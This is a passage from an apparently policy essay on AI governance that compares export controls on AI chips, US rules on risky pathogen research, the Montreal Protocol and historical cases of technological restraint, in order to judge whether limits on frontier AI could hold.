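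The new policy goes further than the 2017 framework, but much of it still depends on what scientists report about their own work. They must state in writing whether a project falls into either group, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A false answer has at least a 75 per cent chance of escaping a random audit in any one year, though a scientist who is caught can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and the U.S. government notes that stopping all such work would require a new statute.

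Agencies had until mid-October to create the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions. Another clause gives departments until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. The 2025 suspension of funding for "potential" cases stays in force until both the guidance and the review body exist, which gives officials who want to fund the research a reason to finish. Lipsitch was less sure of this policy than of the 2024 one. He said its effects could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

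On paper, the policy is stricter now than it was in 2014, so it has not simply eroded. Presidents loosened and tightened the rules in turn, and Congress never put a ban into law. The rules were weakly applied throughout because the agencies that funded the research also decided which projects the rules covered.

### Chips for China

In October 2022 the Biden administration required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which officials would refuse by default. Nvidia responded with slower versions that fell just below the limits. The administration restricted those a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. Up to that point the controls had tightened repeatedly, even though the company that lost the most from them was among the richest in the world.

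The administration began loosening the restrictions in July 2025, when it decided to allow H20 sales again. In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States and pay a 25 per cent tariff, and could send China no more than half the quantity they sold to American customers.

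None of this required a vote in Congress. Officials could grant licences under the same discretion they had used to refuse them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

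Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If these were all H200s at about $25,000 each, that would be just under 100,000 chips, about a ninth of the number approved by May. Yet about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia recorded most of those chips as sales in another quarter or had not yet counted them as sales.

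They were waiting for permission from the Chinese government, which restricted H200 imports to push its technology companies towards domestic chips. For much of 2026, Chinese policy limited these sales more than American policy did. Counting American approvals would therefore exaggerate how much the looser American rule had changed what Chinese developers could use.

It is also debatable whether the H200 decision counts as erosion. A fixed limit on chip performance grows stricter as technology improves, since the banned chips fall further behind the best ones. By November 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Letting China buy older chips could be a reasonable update if the aim was to keep it a certain distance behind, but it weakened the rule if the aim was to keep China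 below a certain level of computing power. Kessler defended the change by saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Officials never settled on one aim, which made it easier to describe a concession as an update.

The stricter limits on newer chips also had gaps. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, because the rules governed where a chip went more than who used it. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that a recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case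 went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. A department spokesman said that officials had followed proper procedure.

Policy changed direction again in November 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials reportedly suspected the executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The board had reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump lobbied the directors. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through overseas data centres. Nvidia said the next day that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but did not explain why. A week later the department restricted exports to Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia.

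The scandal helped members of Congress who already wanted tighter controls on chips. They may attach these controls to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and the leaders of both parties in the House support doing so. One proposal that Lau and colleagues describe, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. A future president would need the consent of Congress to undo a statute, and so could not simply repeat the decision of December 2025. But Congress would also have to keep the definition of "most advanced" up to date, and the email law shows that it may fail to do so.

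### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 bound governments to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs, because the United States and its allies disagreed with the European Community about what kind to set. Two months later British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring.

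In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. They soon strengthened the agreement. In London in 1990 they agreed to end production and use by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

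Few companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont accounted for about a quarter of world output. DuPont had fought regulation for years, but it accepted the case for international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It could expect to sell substitutes. Companies had slowed their search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, so the prospect of limits helped to produce them. Once DuPont had spent heavily on substitutes, it would lose if competitors kept selling cheap CFCs. Patashnik's argument applies to this treaty because a former opponent had made an investment that depended on the rule.

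The treaty also told members to stop trading in controlled substances with countries that stayed outside. A country that refused to join would lose its main suppliers without gaining an export market. A fund set up in 1990 paid developing countries' extra costs. These threats and payments did what Barrett's model calls for, but the model also implies that some countries would have acted without them. The United States would have gained even from acting alone. American officials estimated in 1987 that the protocol would bring the country benefits of around $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion.

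Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers through an "adjustment", which binds all of them without new ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority is enough. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The adjustment procedure allowed negotiators to accept a weak target in 1987 that members could tighten later, without returning to every parliament each time the evidence of harm grew.

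The Montreal Protocol also eroded in places. American farmers used methyl bromide to fumigate strawberry fields, and for 2005, when rich countries were supposed to stop using it, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 use. The exemptions shrank almost every year and had nearly disappeared by 2016. In 2018 scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Much of the increase came from eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on the violations, and emissions fell again within a couple of years.

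### What carries over to AI

| Condition | Ozone-damaging gases | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Other chemicals cool a refrigerator nearly as well | Partial: safer models can do many jobs, but may not match the most capable ones |
| Few producers | A handful of chemical companies | Holds for now, for both models and chips |
| Trade measures | Members cut off trade with outsiders | Partial: chip exports give leverage, but China is building its own chips |
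| Adjustment without new ratification | Written into the 1987 text | Available to any drafter, if legislators will accept it |

The comparison between refrigerants and AI is weakest on substitutes. Refrigerator owners wanted cold food and did not care which gas produced it, but an AI company's customers often want the ability that makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from a narrow ability, such as giving detailed help with making pathogens, developers might be able to remove it and keep the rest. If it comes from a model's general ability to plan and act on its own, they may have no equivalent product to sell.

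AI, like CFCs, has few producers, and chip production is even more concentrated than model production. But the governments with the most leverage over chips are close to the companies that make them, and in 2025 the American government gave up some of that leverage. Trade measures against CFCs mostly targeted countries that needed to buy them, whereas China can make its own chips, though worse ones, and restrictions have given it more reason to improve them.

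The European Commission already has something like the power to adjust restrictions, because it can change the threshold for models with "systemic risk" unless Parliament or the member states object. It could use that power to loosen the rule as well as tighten it.

The table omits what may be the most important condition, which is whether the main producer countries expect to gain from a restriction. By 1988 most governments accepted that CFCs were destroying ozone, and the biggest producer country expected to gain by stopping. The leading AI powers have no comparable estimate of the gains from limiting frontier models, and their governments mostly expect to lose by accepting a limit.

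### Holding, eroding and tightening

Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and people study the Montreal Protocol partly because it succeeded. The cases suggest that a restriction tightens when the companies it binds have something else to sell and members can strengthen it without negotiating a new agreement. Restrictions tend to loosen when a single official can relax them and those they hurt have kept their business and their access to that official. The chip controls fit that description in 2025. The virus rules fit it less well, since administrations of both parties later tightened them, but their enforcement was also left to people with a reason to be lenient.

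Writing a restriction into a statute protects it from a president who changes his mind, but makes it more likely to drift. Leaving it to an agency avoids drift only if the agency wants to keep up, and otherwise invites reversal. The Montreal Protocol reduced this conflict by making existing limits hard to abandon and further cuts fairly easy to agree on. American legislators could do something similar for AI by fixing a minimum in law and letting an agency go beyond it. The July draft of the FRONTIER Act did the opposite by letting officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. Changing that clause would have removed the easiest route to drift, though it would not have created substitutes or won over the developers.

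## The historical record of technologies that were held back

Several researchers have looked for technologies that were possible and useful but that people did not build, and they have found many. These are counterexamples to the argument, often made by pessimists about restriction, that history shows people sooner or later build whatever is possible and useful, so nobody should expect AI to be an exception.

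*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas for the legal site Verfassungsblog, describes some technologies that were held back. A few were delayed for a long time. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Others were projects that governments considered and dropped, such as the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas has said in online comments that his full list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more work. He rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the lesson carries over to advanced AI, and he calls these ratings subjective.

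In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists about ten valuable technologies that she guesses have advanced far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetic engineering of people and much of medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace did not measure how much these concerns slowed any of the technologies.

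AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, later adopted the strictest definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because it might harm others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated: solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists eleven cases the group has not investigated, including airships and genetically modified crops.

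The count therefore drops from about 160 to three as the standard gets stricter. Some of that drop occurs because each investigation takes a long time, but a looser standard also lets in cases that have little to do with politics.

### Restraint or failure?

One reader of Maas's essay objected that he had not separated technologies people chose to give up from those that failed for technical, economic or military reasons, and gave the electric car as an example. Maas wrote that electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and lost it because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. The reader thought poor batteries were a much more likely cause. Another reader replied that the causes are hard to separate, since short range was one reason people saw electric cars as feminine, and more investment might have produced better batteries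 sooner.

The objection seems right about electric cars, because they came back once batteries improved. It also applies to several other items on the list. Designers of nuclear-powered aircraft never found a good way to shield the crew without making the plane too heavy. Excalibur, an American plan for a space laser powered by a nuclear explosion, never worked. AI Impacts lists Excalibur separately from the technologies it counts as resisted temptations.

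Maas anticipates part of this objection, arguing that people often assume afterwards that a project must have been hopeless, because otherwise some government would have raced to finish it. This mistake surely happens, but someone collecting examples of restraint can easily make the opposite one and count a hopeless project as restraint. Maas says that concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure seems to have driven restraint in only a few cases. Most of his 160 cases are therefore weak evidence about what politics can do, even if they are good evidence that technology does not advance by itself.

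### Six cases

The table lists six technologies that writers on both sides often cite. The figures for nuclear power and geoengineering are rough estimates from AI Impacts.

| Technology | Value forgone | Producers | Main opponents | Instrument | How long it has held | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Security and status | Dozens of states could build them; nine have them | The two superpowers; campaigners | Treaty, inspections, defence guarantees, threats | Since 1970, with leaks | Iraq, Libya and North Korea, among others |
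| Biological weapons | Probably small for most armies | Any state with good laboratories | Governments and scientists | Treaty without inspections | Since 1975 | Huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Small against protected troops | Any state with a chemical industry; eight declared stocks | Governments; much of industry backed the ban | Treaty with inspections | Since 1997 | Syria; allegations against Russia and in Sudan |
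| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | A few reactor makers, many utilities | Local residents, environmental groups | Referendums, closure laws, costly safety rules | Austria since 1978; Italy since 1987 | No secret plants; Sweden and Belgium dropped their phase-outs |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Lower costs for some farmers | A handful of seed companies | Consumers, environmental groups, some governments | Case-by-case approval, national bans | Since 1998 | Unapproved varieties in some imports |
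| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | No established industry; several states could do it | Climate scientists, environmental groups | Mostly informal norms | Since the idea's proposal in 1974 | Small balloon launches by an American start-up |

### Nuclear weapons and the forecasts of the 1960s

The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to make atomic weapons once it was able to. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). He also warned of a world with 15 to 25. There were five recognised nuclear states in 1970, according to History News Network. There are nine today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened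 escalation risks* (2026).

In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) reviewed six decades of nuclear proliferation forecasts and found them consistently too pessimistic. Early forecasters mostly asked which countries had the technical ability to build a bomb, and paid too little attention to which ones wanted it. The outcomes below exclude weapons that countries had only on loan from an ally.

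| Forecast | Possible new nuclear states | Those that built the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 | China, France, India |
| Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, 1963 | 8 | China, India, Israel, South Africa |
| The writer Leonard Beaton, 1966, looking ahead to 1995 | 24 | Pakistan, South Africa |

Beaton had done much better four years earlier. In 1962 he and John Maddox examined both the political mood and the technical ability of ten countries. They described only China as wanting the bomb, and India and Israel as keeping the option open. These three went on to build it and the other seven did not. China's 1964 test alarmed forecasters, and Beaton's next forecast was perhaps the gloomiest of the Cold War.

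Policy affected which countries wanted nuclear weapons, so the record is evidence about restraint even if most countries gave up nothing they wanted. West Germany and Japan needed their own bombs less because the United States promised to defend them, and American officials pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes in the 1970s. *Differential Technology Development* argues that political pressure mattered more than the law in keeping the bomb from spreading. Forecasts that many countries would get the bomb may also have helped to prevent that outcome, since the fear Kennedy expressed was one reason the superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

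The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the best evidence that politics can hold back a technology that some states badly want. But it let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them. An agreement to cap frontier AI would have to restrain those in the lead, which the Baruch Plan failed to do with the bomb.

The system is also under strain. The treaty's members ended their review conference in May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired that February. SIPRI (2026) reports that the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 ended continuous international monitoring there. Supporters of an AI treaty who cite those strikes as a precedent for enforcement would also have to account for this loss of monitoring,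 because bombing a facility can leave outsiders knowing less about what remains.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. Britain's draft included on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them. Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their germ weapons programme at the end of 1971. It became the largest ever and continued at least into the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat.

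Most other states seem to have complied, but they may have given up little. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because his advisers saw little military use for biological weapons in a country that had nuclear ones. Grace, who puts biological weapons on her list, wonders whether they "just aren't useful". Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons, yet they spent heavily on biological ones and risked exposure, which is some evidence that they are useful. If so, other governments gave up more than it seems. Nobody knows how many would have built such weapons without the treaty.

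If the Soviet Union had been the only violator among the 190 current members of the Biological Weapons Convention, 99.5 per cent of them would have complied, but the Soviet programme would still have been the largest biological weapons programme in history. When a technology lets one violator do most of the damage, the share of states that comply is a poor measure of safety.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It has 193 members, and in 2023 the inspectors confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Demand for these weapons had fallen, because gas does little against troops with masks and armies had better ways to destroy targets. Even so, the treaty led governments to destroy, at great expense, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that they had chosen to keep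 until then.

The American chemical industry's trade association lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty let companies go on making ordinary chemicals and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. The industry had thousands of plants, all open to inspection, but it supported a strict ban because hardly any of its income came from the banned product. AI developers are in a different position, since a ban would cover the models they most want to sell.

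Syria violated the Chemical Weapons Convention despite inspections. It joined in 2013 and declared its weapons, and by 2016 inspectors thought they had overseen the end of the programme. The OPCW later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Investigators exposed these violations within a few years, while the Soviet germ programme stayed largely hidden for about two decades. Even after this exposure, Syria became likely to comply only when a new government took over and promised in 2025 to cooperate. The OPCW also confirmed in 2025 that riot control agent, which the treaty forbids as a weapon of war, was present on battlefields in Ukraine. Several states asked Russia to explain, but a treaty body has few ways to punish a great power beyond embarrassing it.

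### Nuclear power

The Austrian government had completed a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when it held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to use it. Voters rejected it by 50.5 per cent to 49.5, and the plant never opened. Cost cannot explain the result, because most of the money had already been spent. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Germany shut its last working reactors in 2023.

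In the United States, the effects of policy are harder to separate from those of cost. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that American safety oversight increased the cost of building a nuclear plant tenfold. It also reports that the cost per kilowatt fell until about 1970 as companies built more reactors. Regulation and public opposition then cut the number of new plants, so builders learned less and reactors stayed expensive. On this account, a regulation that only slows construction can do lasting damage to a technology.

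Other causes also contributed. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled many reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A tenfold effect from regulation alone therefore seems too high. Policy clearly restrained nuclear power in Austria and Italy, while in the United States both policy and economics did.

AI Impacts also suggests why regulators restrict technologies that could bring billions of dollars in benefits. Officials are blamed when something they approved goes wrong, but get little credit when it goes well and almost no blame for refusing something useful. An AI licensing agency might be cautious for the same reason, though probably less so if its minister wanted the country to win an AI race.

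Restrictions on nuclear power have also weakened. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010, but six are still running. Belgium repealed its own phase-out law in 2025. Governments in both countries changed their minds about energy, so no company had to break the law.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European farmers grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that regulators approved in 1998, and most of it grows in Spain. The EU approved no new varieties between 1998 and 2004. In 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled against the EU's delays in a case brought by the United States, Canada and Argentina, but European farmers still planted very little. After a change in the law in 2015, more than half the member states banned growing these crops on some or all of their land.

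In this case, the approval system made veto points work against the technology. A seed company needs permission for each crop, and national governments have rarely reached the majority needed to grant it, so stalemate kept seeds from being planted.

European restrictions on genetically modified food did not have to overcome strong demand. Supermarkets dropped it because shoppers disliked it, and the gains went mainly to farmers and seed companies. Politicians left modified animal feed alone, and livestock farmers depended on it. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and soya meal a year to feed animals, most of it genetically modified.

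Europe's restriction on genetically modified crops is also local. Farmers elsewhere plant around 200 million hectares of them, and Europe's refusal did little to stop this. That doesn't matter to a voter who only wants the crops kept out of nearby fields, but it would matter a great deal if the danger came from the crops existing anywhere. EU negotiators also agreed in December 2025 to loosen the rules for many gene-edited plants.

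### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Nobody has done it on a significant scale.

Free-riding on a shared benefit does not explain why no country has acted alone. On those figures, a country that received just 1 per cent of the benefits would gain $10 billion to $100 billion a year, at least as much as the whole programme would cost, so many countries could profit by paying for it themselves.

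Informal pressure, mostly on research, partly explains why solar geoengineering has been held back. Scientists avoided the subject for decades, fearing that it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an essay arguing for research on it, and AI Impacts reports that the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Outdoor experiments still met resistance. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to fly a balloon in northern Sweden to test equipment, without releasing any particles, but cancelled the flight after Indigenous Sámi leaders and environmental groups objected. Opponents argue that the method is unproven, but their opposition also blocks the research that could test it.

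Solar geoengineering is a weaker example of restraint than its estimated benefit of trillions of dollars suggests. Most of the benefit lies in the future, and the side effects could include changed rainfall in countries that had no say. A government that acted alone might be blamed for the next drought anywhere. AI Impacts is not surprised that nobody has deployed the technology yet, and considers the lack of research stronger evidence of restraint. Almost no binding rules are involved, so the case is better evidence of what scientists and campaigners can do than of what legislatures can do. Legislators would face a harder test if warming became bad enough for a large country to want to go ahead.

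### What a list of cases can prove

A list like Maas's can refute the claim that nobody ever holds back a useful technology, but it cannot show how often people do so, because it includes only cases of restraint. If there had been 300 tempting technologies in history, 160 cases of restraint would be more than half of them, but if there had been 16,000, it would be 1 per cent. AI Impacts also begins by searching for cases of restraint and then picks promising ones, which is a sensible way to learn how restraint works but cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

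Nobody can simply count the rest, because abandoned ideas leave few traces. Maas points out that feared weapons and collapsed treaties are well known, while proposals that officials quietly dropped end up as footnotes or stay secret. He concludes that people underestimate how common restraint is. Analysts' language can have the same effect. Pelopidas (2011) argues that the word "proliferation" biases how experts read the nuclear record, stressing some parts and hiding others. Countries that never wanted the bomb can then look like exceptions that need a special explanation.

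A more systematic list would still have this bias. Vaynman and Volpe's study of arms control includes all the technologies that states have used to arm themselves with distinct weapons in the modern era. This avoids choosing cases by how well the controls worked, but it leaves out every weapon that no state ever adopted, so a rate of restraint calculated from it would be too low.

The famous cases are also a biased sample, because both spectacular violations, such as the Soviet germ programme, and spectacular successes, such as non-proliferation, attract attention. Both are more extreme than the ordinary case, which is probably a technology that a few people wanted, some others disliked and nobody fought very hard over.

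Much of what these lists call restraint is also only delay. Grace's examples include the slow testing of Covid vaccines, which reached the public anyway. In 1974, scientists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They agreed on safety rules the next year at a conference at Asilomar in California, and mostly carried on. Sandberg discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that every important technological capability will eventually be obtained unless research effectively stops. Nobody can test this on a few centuries of evidence, and none of the cases refutes it, since most have lasted less than a lifetime.

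Delay can still be enough. Thirty years without a dangerous AI system would be very valuable if researchers could use that time to learn how to build a safe one, but less so if the same danger came back each time someone wanted a more capable model.

### Which features frontier AI shares

The six cases suggest that restraint usually holds most widely where demand is low. It has held almost everywhere for germ weapons, poison gas and the cloning of babies, but only in some countries for nuclear power, which was in higher demand. Geoengineering has not yet met strong demand. Nuclear weapons come closest to being an exception, though nine states have them. A restriction on frontier AI would probably have to cover every leading developer while many customers and governments still wanted the product.

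Sandberg draws similar lessons from a wider set of bans, including failed ones on margarine, strong encryption and recreational drugs. In his view, a ban can work if the equipment is large, costly and visible, if few people want the technology, or if one authority makes and enforces the decision. Maas adds that, in the past, single countries found it easier to hold back technologies that took a long time to build and earned nothing during that time. The scores below are judgements based on the cases, and some features matter more than others.

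| Feature that helped | Where it helped | Optimists on frontier AI | Sceptics on frontier AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people want it | Cloned babies, poison gas | Nobody wants a system that would kill its owner | Buyers want the abilities that make it dangerous | Weak |
| No profit on the way | Geoengineering | A rule could leave today's models on sale and stop the next | Each new model earns money | Weak |
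| Large, visible equipment | Nuclear weapons | The biggest training runs need huge data centres | Training looks like other computing, and needs less of it each year | Partial, probably falling |
| Few producers | Nuclear weapons, at first | A few companies and chip makers matter | Rivals follow within months, and copies spread | Partial |
| Approval needed first | Nuclear power, European crops | Legislators can write such a rule | No country has one that can stop frontier training | Weak now, but changeable |
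| Public dislike | Nuclear power, European crops | Most voters expect harm from AI | People dislike data centres and use the models | Partial |
| Strong states enforce it | Nuclear weapons | The United States and China could gain from a joint limit | Each would have to limit itself | Weak |
| Small leaks do little harm | Nuclear power, crops | Harm may grow with the number of systems | One system may be enough | Unknown |

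Maas thought in 2022 that these features were mostly weaker or missing for AI. Public dislike of AI has grown considerably since then, which counts against his view on that point. But dislike of nuclear power usually stopped construction after residents, courts or voters gained a point in the process where they could block it. Opponents of AI have found such a point for data centres but not yet for models.

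The equipment used to train AI may not stay easy to spot. AI Impacts notes that an official may struggle to tell a data centre that is training a new AI model from one that is updating a search engine. Inspectors could look inside, and the very largest training runs currently stand out. But if training keeps getting more efficient, AI would become more like the technologies that Sandberg finds hardest to ban.

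The table understates the optimists' argument about demand. Grace says the whole world coordinates on not eating sand without any treaty, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. She also points out that countries with different cultures have converged on similar caution over altering human embryos. A Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui after he announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, though no treaty required this. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Grace thinks governments might hold back from advanced AI out of fear for themselves.

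She models this as a two-player game. A player who builds AI loses 1. If either builds it, there is some chance that everything is destroyed and each player loses 10. If they survive, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. If the chance of destruction is 50 per cent, building alone loses 1 on average, so a player should hold back if they expect the other to. If the other builds, holding back loses 10 on average and building loses 6, so each player does best by copying the other.

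With Grace's payoffs, mutual restraint is stable only if the chance of destruction is above 45 per cent. Below that, each player would rather build. She stresses that she made the numbers up and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of research. If each player loses 100 from destruction instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent. In a survey she cites, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. Whether restraint would be in a government's interest may therefore depend on how much worse it thinks extinction is than defeat by a rival, and the historical cases don't help to settle that.

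"None of the bans have been watertight," Sandberg writes, and the cases in the table support him. This hardly matters for reactors and crops, because the risk grows roughly in proportion to their number, so a ban that stops most of them removes most of the risk. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a restriction on AI that worked as well as the one on nuclear weapons would still fail, because it would leave several states with the dangerous system. If the harm comes instead from millions of people using many systems, a leaky restriction could prevent most of it.

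## Whether a disaster or an election can change the politics

Someone can accept most of what Olson, Tsebelis and Krehbiel wrote and still expect strict limits on AI. On this view, politics usually changes little but occasionally changes very fast, so a long record of failed bills is a poor guide to what legislators will do after a disaster or a change of government.

### Long calm and sudden change

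Frank Baumgartner, who later led the lobbying study described above, and Bryan Jones set out the theory of punctuated equilibrium in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), borrowing the term from biology. Legislators can attend to only a few problems at once, so they leave most subjects to small groups of specialists, typically a committee, an agency and the industry concerned. Such a group keeps control as long as outsiders approve of its subject or ignore it. When bad news changes how people see the subject, opponents take it to other committees, the courts or the states. That produces more bad news, and policy can change a great deal in a few years.

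In the 1950s one congressional committee and one federal commission ran American nuclear power policy, and most press coverage was friendly. Around 1970 the coverage turned critical, and other committees, state regulators and judges became involved. By 1977 Congress had abolished both the original committee and the commission.

Jones and Baumgartner later found a similar pattern in federal budgets. Most programmes' budgets barely change from one year to the next, while a few change enormously, and both kinds of change are more common than a bell curve would predict. They attributed this to friction, in which veto points and limited attention hold back small pressures, but a pressure big enough to get through tends to cause a big change.

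John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy changes only when officials see a problem, someone has a worked-out proposal, and the political mood is favourable. He called the short period when all three conditions are met a policy window. A disaster can draw officials' attention to the problem and an election can make the mood favourable, but someone must already have written the proposal.

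### The drug law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the American drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. His 1961 bill would have made companies prove that new drugs worked and license their patents to competitors after three years. In June 1962, senators' staff and Kennedy administration officials agreed on a much weaker version without telling him.

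On 15 July *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept a sedative called thalidomide off the American market. Pregnant women abroad had taken it, and around 10,000 babies had been born with missing limbs and other defects. The Senate passed a stronger bill on 23 August by 78 votes to 0. Kennedy signed the final law on 10 October, 87 days after the newspaper story.

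From 1938 a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed time, normally 60 days. Kelsey had blocked thalidomide by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. The 1962 law made companies wait for approval, so a drug could no longer go on sale because officials had done nothing. Josh Gottheimer's AI bill follows the older rule, since a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

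The law only partly fit the disaster. The new requirement to prove that drugs work addressed Kefauver's complaint more than the parents', since thalidomide did work as a sedative and Kelsey had stopped it under the old rules. The tighter rules on drug trials were more relevant, because the manufacturer had given thalidomide samples to more than 1,000 American doctors. Congress did not restore the patent clause, which had threatened profits most.

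If AI legislation followed this pattern, a disaster would help pass an existing bill, but without the provision that would cost companies the most. Advocates therefore have reason to care about the details of bills that have no chance of passing today.

Policy can also change in sudden bursts and still be unreliable. Suppose, for illustration, that serious AI accidents happen at random about once every two years, and that one in three leads to a strict law. The average wait for a law is then six years, and the chance of one within two years is only about 28 per cent. That delay is acceptable for a danger that grows over decades.

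### A pandemic without a ban

Nate Soares argued that if Covid did not bring a ban on risky virus research, a warning shot from AI, meaning a harmful event short of catastrophe, will not bring strict limits on AI either. In early 2021 he advised people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers, to work hard on getting governments to act sensibly about dangerous pathogens, as practice for AI. By his account, the only people pushing for the research were about half a dozen scientists who found it interesting. In 2022 there was still no ban, although experts could not rule out that the pandemic had started in a laboratory.

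He had some sympathy for the hope that sensible advisers would be more senior, and so more influential, by the time of the next disaster. But he thought anyone relying on it had to explain why those advisers would be so much more persuasive in 2041 than in 2021.

Governments have since done slightly better than he suggested. The American funding ban came in July 2026, more than six years after the first Covid cases, from a president who blamed a Chinese laboratory for the pandemic. An election therefore seems to have achieved something the pandemic alone did not.

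### Replies to Soares

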